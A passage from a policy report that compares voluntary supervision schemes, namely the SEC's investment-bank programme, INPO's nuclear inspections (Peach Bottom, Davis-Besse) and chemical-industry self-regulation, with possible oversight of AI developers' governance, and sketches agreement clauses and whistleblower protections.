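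However, a supervisor doesn't need a statute to ask for more capital. The staff seem to have barely tried persuasion, their main tool. They could also have threatened to withdraw the exemption, although withdrawing it from an already weak firm would have signalled to every lender that the SEC had lost confidence. That threat would have been much safer in 2005, when Bear Stearns was applying to join and wanted the SEC's approval, but the SEC approved the firm early.

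A second audit suggests that the law was not the only cause. The same division ran a compulsory programme under which 146 broker-dealers had to file information about the risks in their groups. Nearly a third of the firms that should have filed did not, and staff examined only six firms' filings in depth. Edward Markey, the congressman who wrote the 1990 law behind the programme, said the SEC had failed to implement that law diligently, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms*. New powers might not have saved Bear Stearns if the SEC was neglecting those it already had.

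After Bear Stearns fell, the SEC used no new legal powers to get the remaining firms to increase their liquidity and borrow for longer periods. As in London in 1974, firms accepted more demands from their supervisor once they were frightened. The changes came too late for Lehman Brothers, which announced on 15 September 2008 that it would file for bankruptcy.

No firm is known to have left the programme because it disliked a finding. The members collapsed, found a buyer or moved to another supervisor. Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which gave the Federal Reserve legal powers over them. They probably did so because the Federal Reserve could lend to them in an emergency and the SEC could not. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* points out that the SEC had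 no investment bank groups left to supervise when Cox announced the programme's closure.

### Whether the 2004 rule raised leverage

Besides faulting the programme's weak supervision, some critics say the 2004 rule removed a limit on borrowing and let investment banks take on far too much debt. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, argued in August 2008 that large broker-dealers had lost money because of inadequate capital and a lack of constraints on debt.

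An audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General gave this argument some support. It explains that before the rule, these broker-dealers had to keep their debt below 15 times their net capital or meet a separate minimum for net capital. The programme set no limit on leverage.

The staff replied that Pickard had misread the old rule. They said the limit he described, 12 times net capital, applied to only one method of calculating capital, and that the broker-dealers in the programme had not been under an explicit limit of that kind before 2004. They added that broker-dealer rules did not apply to Bear Stearns' parent company, which had different capital standards.

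The staff's argument seems stronger. The audit presents the 15-to-1 limit as one of two alternatives, so the 2004 change did not remove a limit from firms that had been using the other. The 33-to-1 ratio also describes the whole group, whereas the old rule covered only the broker-dealer. A fairer criticism of the SEC is that, after obtaining the right to examine the whole group, it saw that leverage was high and did nothing to reduce it.

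### The failures under statutory supervision

The SEC's staff also argued in their defence that firms with compulsory supervisors failed in the same months, including the bank IndyMac, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the insurer AIG. They compared their rules to a levee built ten feet high, when international standards called for eight, that was then hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge.

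Cox agreed that the problem went beyond his agency, writing that bank risk models throughout the United States had left out a mortgage collapse on that scale. The SEC had taken its capital standard from bank supervisors, so Bear Stearns would also have met a statutory requirement that used the same standard.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a statute would have been enough. It is less convincing as an excuse for the programme, because the standard was only part of the job. Continuing supervision is meant to catch what a standard misses. The monitors noticed the concentration in mortgages and the weak risk management, and international standards did not stop them from raising both with the board.

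### The two schemes against the six questions

| Question | Bank of England before the 1979 Act | SEC programme, 2004 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Good for most recognised banks, with yearly interviews that became quarterly after the crisis. | Regular meetings and filings, but poor follow-up of earlier findings. |
| Scope | The whole business and the quality of its managers. Most fringe lenders were outside it until 1974. | Capital, liquidity and risk controls across the group. Staff did not ask boards about risk. |
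| Access | Senior managers and, later, detailed figures. No inspectors. | The group's books and its risk managers. |
| Change | By persuasion, and by granting or delaying recognition. | By persuasion, which staff seldom used before March 2008. |
| Refusal | Loss of valuable privileges, but little effect on a company that had none. | Loss of favourable capital treatment and of European recognition. |
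| Independence | Considerable freedom from ministers, but close to the bankers it judged. | A public regulator, but with about 25 staff and members who were free to leave. |

Both schemes dealt better with the risk of firms refusing to cooperate than the American and British arrangements for AI do. A bank that left would have lost something it used every day, and no firm is known to have left because of a finding. The schemes were weakest at getting firms to change their practices. The Bank at least withheld recognition from companies it did not trust, while the SEC gave its main reward before it had finished checking.

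### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

A safety institute has much less to offer than a central bank. The Bank of England could lend to a discount house when nobody else would. A developer that no longer works with a safety institute can still raise money, train models and sell them. Other departments control the American contracts and export permissions it needs.

Banks also depend on confidence in a way that developers do not. Bear Stearns collapsed within a week of the first rumours, so a bank has good reason to want a respected supervisor to vouch for it. A developer's customers may keep using a model after a bad test result, especially if it is the best one for their work. This might change if insurers or large business customers began asking for an institute's opinion before signing contracts.

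Bank supervisors could at least start with figures. The SEC's staff took false comfort from Bear Stearns's capital ratio, but they also had a warning level that every firm understood. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a developer's staff are to ignore an alarm. An institute that examined governance would have to rely on judgement from the start, as the Discount Office did, and would find it harder to prove to a reluctant company that something was wrong.

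The history of the fringe lenders applies more easily to AI. Credit controls limited lending by the banks that accepted them, and competitors outside the controls took the business. If supervision delayed launches at the developers that agreed to it, customers could turn to Meta, which has refused to sign the European code, or to Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. The supervised developers would then have a reason to ask for lighter supervision or to leave the scheme.

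Both financial authorities also became stricter only after a crisis, and money could repair some of the damage. The lifeboat replaced deposits that customers had withdrawn, and the Federal Reserve helped finance the sale of Bear Stearns. Money would not recall an AI model that thousands of people had already copied, or close the security holes that a swarm of AI agents had opened in other companies' systems.

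## The US nuclear industry's own inspectors

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. INPO is still running, unlike the two financial schemes, which ended after a crisis.

INPO has no statutory powers, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. Joining INPO is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO should therefore be a good test of whether an industry body can examine safety culture without legal powers.

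### Two weeks at a plant

The NRC sometimes sends its own staff to watch INPO at work. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) describes one such visit in September 1990. INPO's team manager first spent a day at the plant. INPO staff then compiled the plant's operating record, the previous findings and the utility's progress reports. The evaluators planned their work by area, such as maintenance or radiation protection, using written objectives that the member utilities had accepted.

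The team had 22 members, including "peers" from elsewhere in the industry, and 18 of the 22 stayed for both weeks. The evaluators walked through the whole plant, including the high-radiation areas, and wrote each fault on a blue card. They gave the utility a sample of 25 to 75 cards and asked whether its staff already knew about each fault and when they would fix it. This tested the organisation as much as the equipment. A safety institute could similarly pick examples from a developer's logs of misbehaving agents and ask who had known about each one.

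Evaluators also followed jobs from start to finish and interviewed workers, supervisors and managers. When they saw someone break a procedure, they might wait a day or two before mentioning it, unless the danger was immediate, to find out whether others did the same. An NRC inspector would have spoken up at once. INPO's method is better for learning about habits, but it lets some bad practice continue.

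The team compared notes every evening and reached its conclusions only after returning to Atlanta, where INPO's managers decided which findings to keep. About two weeks after the visit, a senior INPO executive went back to present the findings to the utility's leaders, who could correct mistakes. The utility responded in writing, then reported on its progress after six months and again six weeks before the next evaluation.

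INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told members that 20 evaluators had just spent two weeks at their plant and found five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant had a 2, and he hoped for a 1.

INPO now varies its visits more. According to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO continuously monitors plant data and visits plants halfway between larger reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The basic INPO team has four people, and INPO adds more if a plant is doing badly. It evaluates each utility's head office every six years, with a follow-up about halfway through, and briefs boards of directors that invite it.

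### Who sees the results

INPO keeps its reports confidential. Polich recommended that NRC observers be allowed to read the final report on an evaluation they had attended. The utility's chief executive hears the rating at the exit meeting, and INPO distributes copies of the report under a policy that its board approves.

That board is one way other chief executives can influence a badly run utility. *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an earlier account of INPO's organisation, lists 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities on the board. Executives from other companies also join some visits, and a plant's co-owners may be INPO members themselves. A chief executive with a poor rating therefore has to face peers who would suffer from an accident at his plant.

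The utilities' insurer adds financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, so its policyholders own it and share its losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. A utility that left INPO would have to find other insurance.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

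In December 1984 INPO found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's evaluators told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers also believed that head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), one of the company's executives, forwarded it to the NRC. It records more than two years of warnings before anyone shut the plant:

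| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1986 | After an early return visit, INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate called its standards "unacceptably low" and wrote again because managers had been so defensive. |
| April 1986 | A small INPO team checked progress. Pate met the two top executives privately about a mistake with the reactor's control rods. |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticised management's weak involvement and defensive attitude. |
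| October 1986 | INPO evaluated the plant again, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. |

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers saw serious misconduct and reported it to the company's managers. When nothing changed, the engineers went to the NRC.

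The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the first information about sleeping operators to 24 March 1987. A week later the agency ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the plant's running reactor within 36 hours. The other reactor was already shut for refuelling. Operators had also left the control room area unattended at times, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). Witnesses later told the company about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

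At the company's request, INPO assembled five industry advisers to help with the recovery. The company then sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with them. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. The NRC was also unpersuaded, and its chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives in September. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that his spokesman had never heard him give a stronger "tongue-lashing".

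INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 that autumn. At the exit meeting the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was bringing him these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate called the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The company then let one of his managers read the file, which held seven inches of interview material but no written conclusions.

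Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He blamed the corporate organisation for the plant's low standards, and wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He enclosed copies for every director and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's chairman. In his covering note to the NRC, Austin wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

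The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their posts. Trout, citing a history of INPO by Joseph Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated this by leaking damaging information to the NRC. "Leaking" seems the wrong word, since Pate openly asked the company to pass the letter on.

The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, then its largest ever, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present and former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The plant stayed shut until the commissioners voted in April 1989 to let it restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of the fine.

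### What INPO could do without the regulator

INPO's evaluators described weak accountability at the company in January 1985, and it was still Pate's main complaint three years later. But the company's leaders could listen to the criticism, draw up another improvement programme and carry on. The insurer, NEIL, did not change their minds either, though the company had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report.

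INPO also missed the worst of the misconduct. It raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown, and learnt the details from the company afterwards. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, and operators were unlikely to sleep on duty while a visiting team was watching. The General Electric engineers saw the misconduct because they were present on every shift, much as an embedded evaluator would be at an AI developer. They also needed someone outside the company to act on what they saw.

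After the shutdown, the company was losing money and could not restart the plant without the NRC's permission, so its directors had a pressing reason to take Pate's criticism seriously. INPO directed their attention to head office when the executives wanted to blame the operators. The NRC was moving towards the same view and might have reached it without INPO. Most likely, the NRC's order made the departures possible and INPO's letter helped to decide who left.

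Trout cites Gunningham and Rees's broader argument that an industry keeps regulating itself only under a constant threat of more regulation. Peach Bottom fits that argument, although the NRC's own warnings in 1986 had achieved no more than INPO's, and the company gave way when it lost the use of its reactors.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier let the owner postpone a shutdown during which the plant would have been inspected for cracks.

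*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force concluded the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. One of INPO's main jobs is to circulate such lessons, so some of the criticism must apply to INPO. The corrosion had also been spreading for several years, long enough for INPO's evaluators to have visited during that time.

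Polich had noticed a possible gap in INPO's inspections in 1990. INPO had no method for making sure that a team checked every objective, and relied on experienced people to spot problems as they watched the work. That approach is good for finding careless habits but poor for finding a slow leak where nobody is working.

The NRC, the statutory regulator, did no better. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Rapid Regulator Response* that on the day in April 2002 when the NRC reported how badly the corrosion at Davis-Besse had reduced safety margins, it also announced that the plant was among the country's top performers.

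INPO began specialised visits in 2003 to look for this kind of corrosion. It now lists safety culture and leadership among the foundations that every team evaluates in its larger plant reviews. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, promised to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed the safety culture. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, allowed a restart in 2004 and continued extra inspections until 2009. The NRC could insist on the culture change because it controlled the restart.

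### Whether INPO made plants safer

INPO writes in the NRC's 2026 report that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer and that far fewer plants receive low ratings. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to measure how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every utility joined, so researchers have no American plants outside the scheme for comparison. Three Mile Island also frightened the companies and led to tighter federal regulation, and operators gained decades of experience, all of which may also have contributed. The falling number of low ratings is weaker evidence than the shutdowns, because INPO awards the ratings.

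INPO's narrower programmes offer a better test. Main generator failures that disrupted output doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the industry began special review visits in 2004. It suspended the visits once performance improved, and INPO resumed monitoring in 2016 after new reliability problems. This pattern suggests that the visits helped, although an unusually bad run of failures would probably have eased anyway, and the new problems came from particular support systems.

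### Four conditions behind the scheme

Several writers want AI developers to learn from INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, found that work on domestic safety regulation was generally optimistic about applying lessons from nuclear power to AI. Trout thinks the Forum might grow into an INPO for AI, but has "a very long way to go". At least four conditions helped INPO, and AI developers only partly share them.

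**One company's accident hurt all the others.** Rees called his history *Hostages of Each Other*. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Compensating victims was a smaller part of the US utilities' shared exposure, because a 1957 law caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

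AI developers share some of this exposure. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, the EU's AI Office questioned about ten companies. But a developer can also win customers from a rival in trouble. Trout expects companies to cut corners on safety if their competitors would suffer most of the consequences. He adds that even well-meaning developers need to share information, because the more developers there are acting alone, the more likely one of them is to make a disastrous misjudgement.

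**When INPO began, most utilities were local monopolies that did not compete for the same customers.** An engineer from one could inspect another's control room without learning anything that would help win its customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks with OpenAI's training team might learn valuable secrets. An AI body could reduce this risk by using only permanent staff, or by limiting visiting peers to subjects such as monitoring and incident response, but it would then lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that INPO relies on. Trout also lists competition law as an obstacle, and an agreement among rivals to delay their launches could look like collusion.

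Safety also saved the utilities money, because good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer has no such obvious saving from postponing a strong model.

**INPO had the backing of a licensing regulator, the NRC.** Frontier AI developers do not need a licence, so no American agency can withdraw one. The government did stop some models in 2026 through export controls, but apparently with little regard for the testers' findings. An AI inspection body could send a developer's board a letter as damning as Pate's, and the directors could ignore it. The EU's AI Office is closer to the NRC, since it can require a company to correct a problem.

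**INPO can keep its findings private because the public regulator, the NRC, also has its own inspectors.** Confidentiality encourages staff to talk and lets INPO's executives share hunches about a problem with a chief executive before it affects performance. If a confidential industry body were the only one examining how AI developers are run, outsiders would have to trust its findings.

A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear companies pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

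### Proposals for an AI version

Trout proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that they own together. The insurance would bring them into a scheme of inspections and shared safety research, with protection from competition law. He works for a company that insures AI risks, but says it did not fund the research. He concedes that Three Mile Island's operators had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident, and takes this as a sign that mutuals work better. But Peach Bottom was insured by a mutual that had the right to see INPO's reports, and this did not prevent the trouble there.

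Google prefers a model with a government supervisor from the start. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar plan. In Google's own version, the body would verify that the most advanced models met national standards before their US release, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*.

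Such a body would have a formal link to an authority that could act on its findings, which INPO lacks. But Google's plan mainly covers standards for how developers build, test and deploy models, and gives less attention to how the developers themselves are run. One of several options from RAND is narrower, an industry consortium that would certify companies' security. None of these proposals goes as far as INPO, which will send a team to watch a night shift and then tell the chief executive that the fault is his.

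### INPO against the six questions

| Question | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Very good. Monitoring continues between visits, and teams return to old findings. |
| Scope | Wide. It covers equipment, daily work, leadership, safety culture and head office. |
| Access | Deep. Evaluators enter the whole plant and interview staff at every level. Philadelphia Electric still resisted sharing its internal investigation. |
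| Change | By pressure from peers, insurers and boards. It cannot order a repair or a shutdown, and Peach Bottom's managers resisted it for years. |
| Refusal | A utility outside INPO cannot buy NEIL's insurance and can expect the NRC's attention. |
| Independence | Independent of any single utility, but utility executives make up its board. Its worst ratings show that it can be harsh. |

INPO's weakest point may soon be what happens when a company refuses to take part, because some newcomers see little reason to join. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

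The NRC plans fewer plant inspections, and Nieh has partly justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO's success may depend partly on the NRC's oversight, so reducing that oversight because INPO works could make INPO less effective. Insurers could make up for some of this, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

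## An agreement on governance and culture, worked through

No safety institute is known to have an agreement that covers a developer's governance and safety culture. One way to judge the idea is to draft such an agreement and imagine a year under it. If the institute has enough skilled staff and the developer signs willingly, the agreement's success would depend mainly on whether the developer stays in it when the institute's findings become unwelcome.

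### Why a firm stays

Economists have studied much the same decision in pollution control, where firms sometimes promise to cut emissions before any law requires it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that firms join because of a background threat of legislation. In a simple version of this reasoning, a firm stays as long as

*b* + *pL* ≥ *c*

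*b* is the benefit of taking part, such as free expert testing and good relations with the government. *p* is the added chance of legislation if the firm leaves, and *L* is what that legislation would cost the firm. *c* is the cost of taking part, including the cost of adverse findings. The figures in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Invented case | *b* | *p* | *L* | *b* + *pL* | *c* | Result |
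|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing only | 10 | 5% | 100 | 15 | 6 | Stays |
| Governance and culture, in a quiet year | 10 | 5% | 100 | 15 | 12 | Stays |
| Governance and culture, after a serious finding | 10 | 5% | 100 | 15 | 40 | Leaves |
| The same finding, with a higher *p* | 10 | 35% | 100 | 45 | 40 | Stays |

This firm easily accepts model testing, and it accepts examination of its governance while the only costs are staff time, lawyers and the risk of a leak. Then the examiners find that managers overrule the safety team to meet launch dates. Fixing this would delay an important product and cost another $28 million, so the firm leaves. It would stay if leaving raised the chance of legislation by at least 30 percentage points, since (40 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.3.

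In the quiet year, the firm has only $3 million to spare, so the examiners can't press for remedies that cost more. They have little influence over *p* or *L*, which depend on legislators. They can raise *b* only slowly, by becoming more useful, but they can lower *c* at once by writing a gentler report.

### What the formula leaves out

*p* can be low even when a law is likely to pass. If Congress has an 80% chance of legislating while the firm takes part and an 85% chance if it leaves, *p* is only five percentage points. A firm that expects a law whether or not it takes part has little reason to put up with an unpleasant examination to prevent one.

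The effect of the Democrats' victory in November is therefore uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and they think the states may act before Congress does. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans, but that both parties are divided. Nobody could reliably estimate *p* for a single developer.

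Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, modelled uncertainty about whether campaigners would trigger a legislative proposal and whether it would pass. In their model, more uncertainty of either kind could either increase or reduce voluntary action by firms.

When there are several developers, each can hope that the others' good behaviour will prevent legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled this problem for an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a shared target. They found that some firms still have a reason to take part even though others benefit without doing so. An AI agreement might therefore survive without Meta's participation.

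The formula also assumes that legislation is a cost. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the chemical company DuPont encouraged environmental rules that raised its rivals' costs. A large AI developer might similarly welcome audits that a small competitor could hardly afford. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. Saxena adds that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws on how developers build models, and that the override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. For a company facing several state laws, *L* might even be negative, in which case the prospect of legislation would not be a threat.

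Finally, executives make these decisions for the company. If a finding costs the firm $2 million, its head of products might lose his job, and he may be the person advising the chief executive on whether to stay in the agreement. A finding also does its damage immediately, while a law might take years. Both factors make leaving more likely than the formula suggests. The agreement should therefore require that serious findings go directly to the board and that only the board can decide to leave.

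### What happened when chemical firms made promises

The formula predicts when a firm will stay, but a firm can stay and do very little. The best-known test of this comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry fell. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

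Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

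King and Lenox (2000) used the toxic emissions that factories reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but they could then estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. So the study gives no good evidence that membership helped, and it does not show that membership did harm.

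Meanwhile the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. The industry improved faster after the programme began, but the members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members. They acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and that the codes cover more than emissions.

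The comparison with AI is imperfect because Responsible Care lacked both penalties and outside examiners, and an agreement with a safety institute would supply the examiners. The study doesn't show how much examiners would have helped, but King and Lenox concluded that a scheme may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate and punish. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

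Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied firms that did have a regulator. They asked which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

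This complicates the case for a high *p*. A threat may keep a firm in the agreement without making its commitment sincere, and close observation seems to improve its conduct more. But the facilities Short and Toffel studied already had legal duties and a regulator that could enforce them, so the observation was not really voluntary. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Xepapadeas (2004) likewise thought that successful schemes may need some compulsory features, because a polluter can sign and then not comply.

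### Eight clauses

An agreement on governance and culture would need at least eight clauses. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Clause | What an agreement can secure | What a binding contract would add | What only legislation can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contact | Monthly meetings all year, whether or not a launch is near | A claim for breach if the meetings stop | Contact with developers that never signed |
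| Board papers | Minutes and risk reports on a few decisions that the examiners choose | A duty to keep the listed papers and hand them over | A power to demand unlisted papers, with a penalty for hiding them |
| Staff interviews and surveys | Private conversations in working hours, and a waiver of confidentiality terms | A promise against retaliation that staff might enforce themselves | Protection that does not need the employer's consent |
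| Incident notice | A call to the institute within 24 hours and a written account within five days | An agreed payment for late notice | The same duty for every developer, and a power to check when it knew |
| Written findings | A report that goes to every director | The examiners' right to the final wording | A right to investigate and report without the developer's help |
| Deadline for reply | 30 days to accept a finding, dispute it or propose a remedy | An arbitrator to decide whether the reply is adequate | An order to carry out the remedy |
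| Publication of non-response | Consent in advance to a short public notice | A defence if the developer claims that the notice broke a confidence | A duty to publish that ministers cannot waive |
| Notice of exit | 90 days' warning and a public reason | Duties that outlast the exit, such as answering open findings | Supervision that continues when the developer wants it to stop |

The middle column looks stronger than it is. If a developer breaks a contract, a court usually awards the other side its financial loss, and an institute loses no money when the developer withholds minutes. The parties could agree in advance on a payment for a breach, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. A judge could order the developer to hand over a particular document, but would be much less willing to order months of frank conversation.

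A contract would still help with narrow promises. Both sides can easily check whether the developer gave notice within 24 hours if they have agreed when the 24 hours start. That should be when any employee on call identifies the incident, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June that did not reach the leaders responsible. Waiting until an executive understood the problem would reward companies whose executives hear bad news late.

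Directors often discuss risk with their lawyers, so board papers may contain legal advice. A company that shows this advice to a government body may lose the right to keep it from people who sue the company. Even a cooperative company's lawyers would therefore remove it from the papers, and the removed passages might include the frankest account of what went wrong. Congress has passed a law that lets banks show privileged documents to their supervisors without giving up the privilege against others. AI developers would need a similar law.

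The notice of non-response should state only that the developer has not answered a finding on governance by the agreed date. Customers and journalists could then ask why. The developer has to consent to this notice when it signs the agreement, because it is unlikely to consent once it has something to hide.

### Protecting the people who talk

An interviewee takes a greater risk than anyone else in the scheme. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts this case and explains that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Much of what an examiner of safety culture wants to hear about is legal,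 so those laws would not protect an employee who reported it. For example, no general law sets how many days a company must spend reviewing a model or requires a manager to listen to an objection.

An agreement can remove some of the danger. The developer can waive its confidentiality and non-disparagement terms for anything that staff tell the examiners, and promise not to ask who said what. A binding contract could expressly give employees the right to enforce that promise. English law allows this, and American courts recognise similar rights. But a dismissed employee would still have to sue the developer and prove why it dismissed her.

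Retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and she denies the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions. As a partial remedy, the developer could tell the institute about every departure from its safety teams, with reasons. The institute could compare these with its private list of interviewees and look for a pattern without revealing any name to the company.

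The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if no other law forbids that failure. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

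Even this bill might not protect what employees say in a culture interview. It might not cover an employee who said that reviews were always rushed but knew of no particular danger that anyone had missed. A better law for these interviews would protect anything an employee says in good faith to an authorised examiner, so that she would not have to work out beforehand whether she was describing a violation.

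### Keeping interviews out of the public record

A government body cannot promise complete secrecy. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records, with exemptions for confidential commercial information and for details whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy. A developer's training plans would therefore probably stay private. It is less clear whether the exemptions would cover an employee's remark that her team is afraid of its manager. The remark may not count as commercial information, and removing her name may not hide her identity if the team is small.

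British institutions are subject to a similar law, which protects information given in confidence, but some of its other exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest in release. In both countries, an agreement can record that the parties expect confidentiality, which strengthens the argument for an exemption but cannot create one. The bill H.R. 9363 would protect what developers tell the US centre, but a clause written for companies' secrets might not protect an employee from her employer.

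Congress is the larger worry in the United States, because the Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no right to withhold records from it. Senator Ed Markey said after the election that Democrats would need "new forests" for all their subpoenas. Examiners could reduce the risk by keeping few notes that identify anyone and destroying raw survey answers as soon as record-keeping law allows, but this would make disputed findings harder to defend. A statute could instead protect the notes and specify who may see them.

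### One finding at a willing firm

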